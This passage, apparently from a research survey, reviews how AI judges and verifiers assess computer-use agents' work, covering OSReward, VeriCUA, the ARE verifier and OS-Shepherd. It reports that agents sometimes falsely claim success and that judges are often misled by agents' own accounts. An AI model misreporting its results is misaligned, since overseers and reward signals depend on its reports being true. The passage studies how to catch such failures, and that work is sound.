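Test output usually shows what passed and failed, but a screenshot shows only one window at one moment, and it may not show whether a file was saved or a setting took effect. The decisive moment can also be anywhere in a long attempt, so a judge may miss it if given only the last few screenshots and may still overlook it if given all of them.

In July 2026, Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested how well 27 general-purpose models use this evidence to judge agents' work. *OSReward* contains 1,019 attempts at web, mobile and desktop tasks, of which 57% failed. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. By default, each model received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions.

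The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time and accepted 11% of failures. It accepted 30% of 284 hard cases, most of which had divided the annotators. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted 54% of all failures and more than 98% of the hard ones. Across the 27 judges, two-thirds of all errors came from accepting an unfinished task as complete.

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the judges' input at a time to see what affected their verdicts. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Removing the text of the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts.

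Screenshots therefore don't protect a judge from the agent's account of its work. The judge accepted so many failures that the agent's claims probably often misled it, though, as in R2E-Gym, the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show this.

Choosing screenshots by relevance may help more than adding recent ones, which would reconcile these results with the Universal Verifier's. Another remedy is to check more than screenshots. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a prompted verifier that can also read files, databases and settings after the agent has finished. It labels each piece of evidence as attested, such as a database query, or asserted, such as the agent's closing message. The closing message can never establish on its own that a requirement has been met.

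| Benchmark | False positives, judge that reads screenshots | False positives, VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (mobile) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the attempts in which the agent falsely reported success. Some of the improvement comes from leaving cases undecided, which the comparison counts as rejections. On AndroidWorld, however, giving VeriCUA the ability to read stored data let it decide more cases and recognise more successes without accepting any more failures.

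The gain is smaller when only a recording is available. On the hard cases from *OSReward*, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a single-pass judge using the same model. But 70% of those cases are failures, which favours a stricter verifier. When accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures are averaged with equal weight, VeriCUA scored 68.3% and the single-pass judge 64.8%, a gain of only 3.5 points.

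### Checking actions against a known answer

Verification is much easier in some environments. *ARE* (2025) simulates a phone with apps for messages, e-mail and shopping, and people specify in advance which actions would complete each task. The verifier ignores searching and reading, and compares the specified actions only with those of the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message. Identifiers must match exactly, a language model judges whether free text is equivalent, and further rules check the order and timing.

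On 450 attempts labelled by hand, this verifier agreed with people 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model given all the same criteria in one prompt. The published precision and recall imply a false positive rate of under 1% for this verifier and about 33% for the single-prompt one. Both used the same model, so breaking the judgement into small comparisons helped a great deal.

This method requires someone to already know the answer, so the verifier can't judge a new request from a user. It also assumes that only one set of changes solves the task, so an agent fails if it sends the right message through a messaging app other than the expected one. A test that accepts only the developer's own solution has the same weakness.

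### Where trained computer-use verifiers get their labels

None of these computer-use verifiers learned from execution labels. The Universal Verifier, VeriCUA and the ARE verifier rely on prompts and fixed rules. The teams that did train a verifier took their labels from other models:

- *OpenWebRL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts by web agents, using GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations. The aim was to replace an expensive judge with a cheaper one during reinforcement learning.
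- Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd on about 97,000 examples from attempts on which several strong judges had agreed. A round of reinforcement learning then concentrated on false successes.

Agreement among judges gives only limited protection against wrong labels. In *OSReward*, the strong judges tended to make mistakes on the same attempts, and a vote among the best three was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. Keeping only the attempts the judges agree on removes many doubtful labels, but a failed attempt that they all mark as a success stays in the training data with the wrong label.

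Training still helped the 9-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd, which accepted 14% of failures in *OSReward*, compared with 40% for the model it started from. On the hard cases, the rate fell from 86% to 42%. It recognised fewer successes (87%, down from 99%), but its average recognition rate across successes and failures rose from 79.4% to 86.3%.

Sun and colleagues also tested OS-Shepherd against the checking programs of OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which were used to train it. Its two versions were the best open judges on the first two benchmarks and close to the leading commercial models on the third. This shows that a verifier trained on models' judgments can predict execution labels on new tasks. Training a verifier on execution labels and testing it against human verdicts would better address the question about coding verifiers.

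The data for such an experiment are becoming easier to produce. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates computer-use tasks and programs to check them, whose verdicts matched those of expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 audited attempts. Labelling with these programs is far cheaper than human labelling, but roughly one label in six would be wrong.
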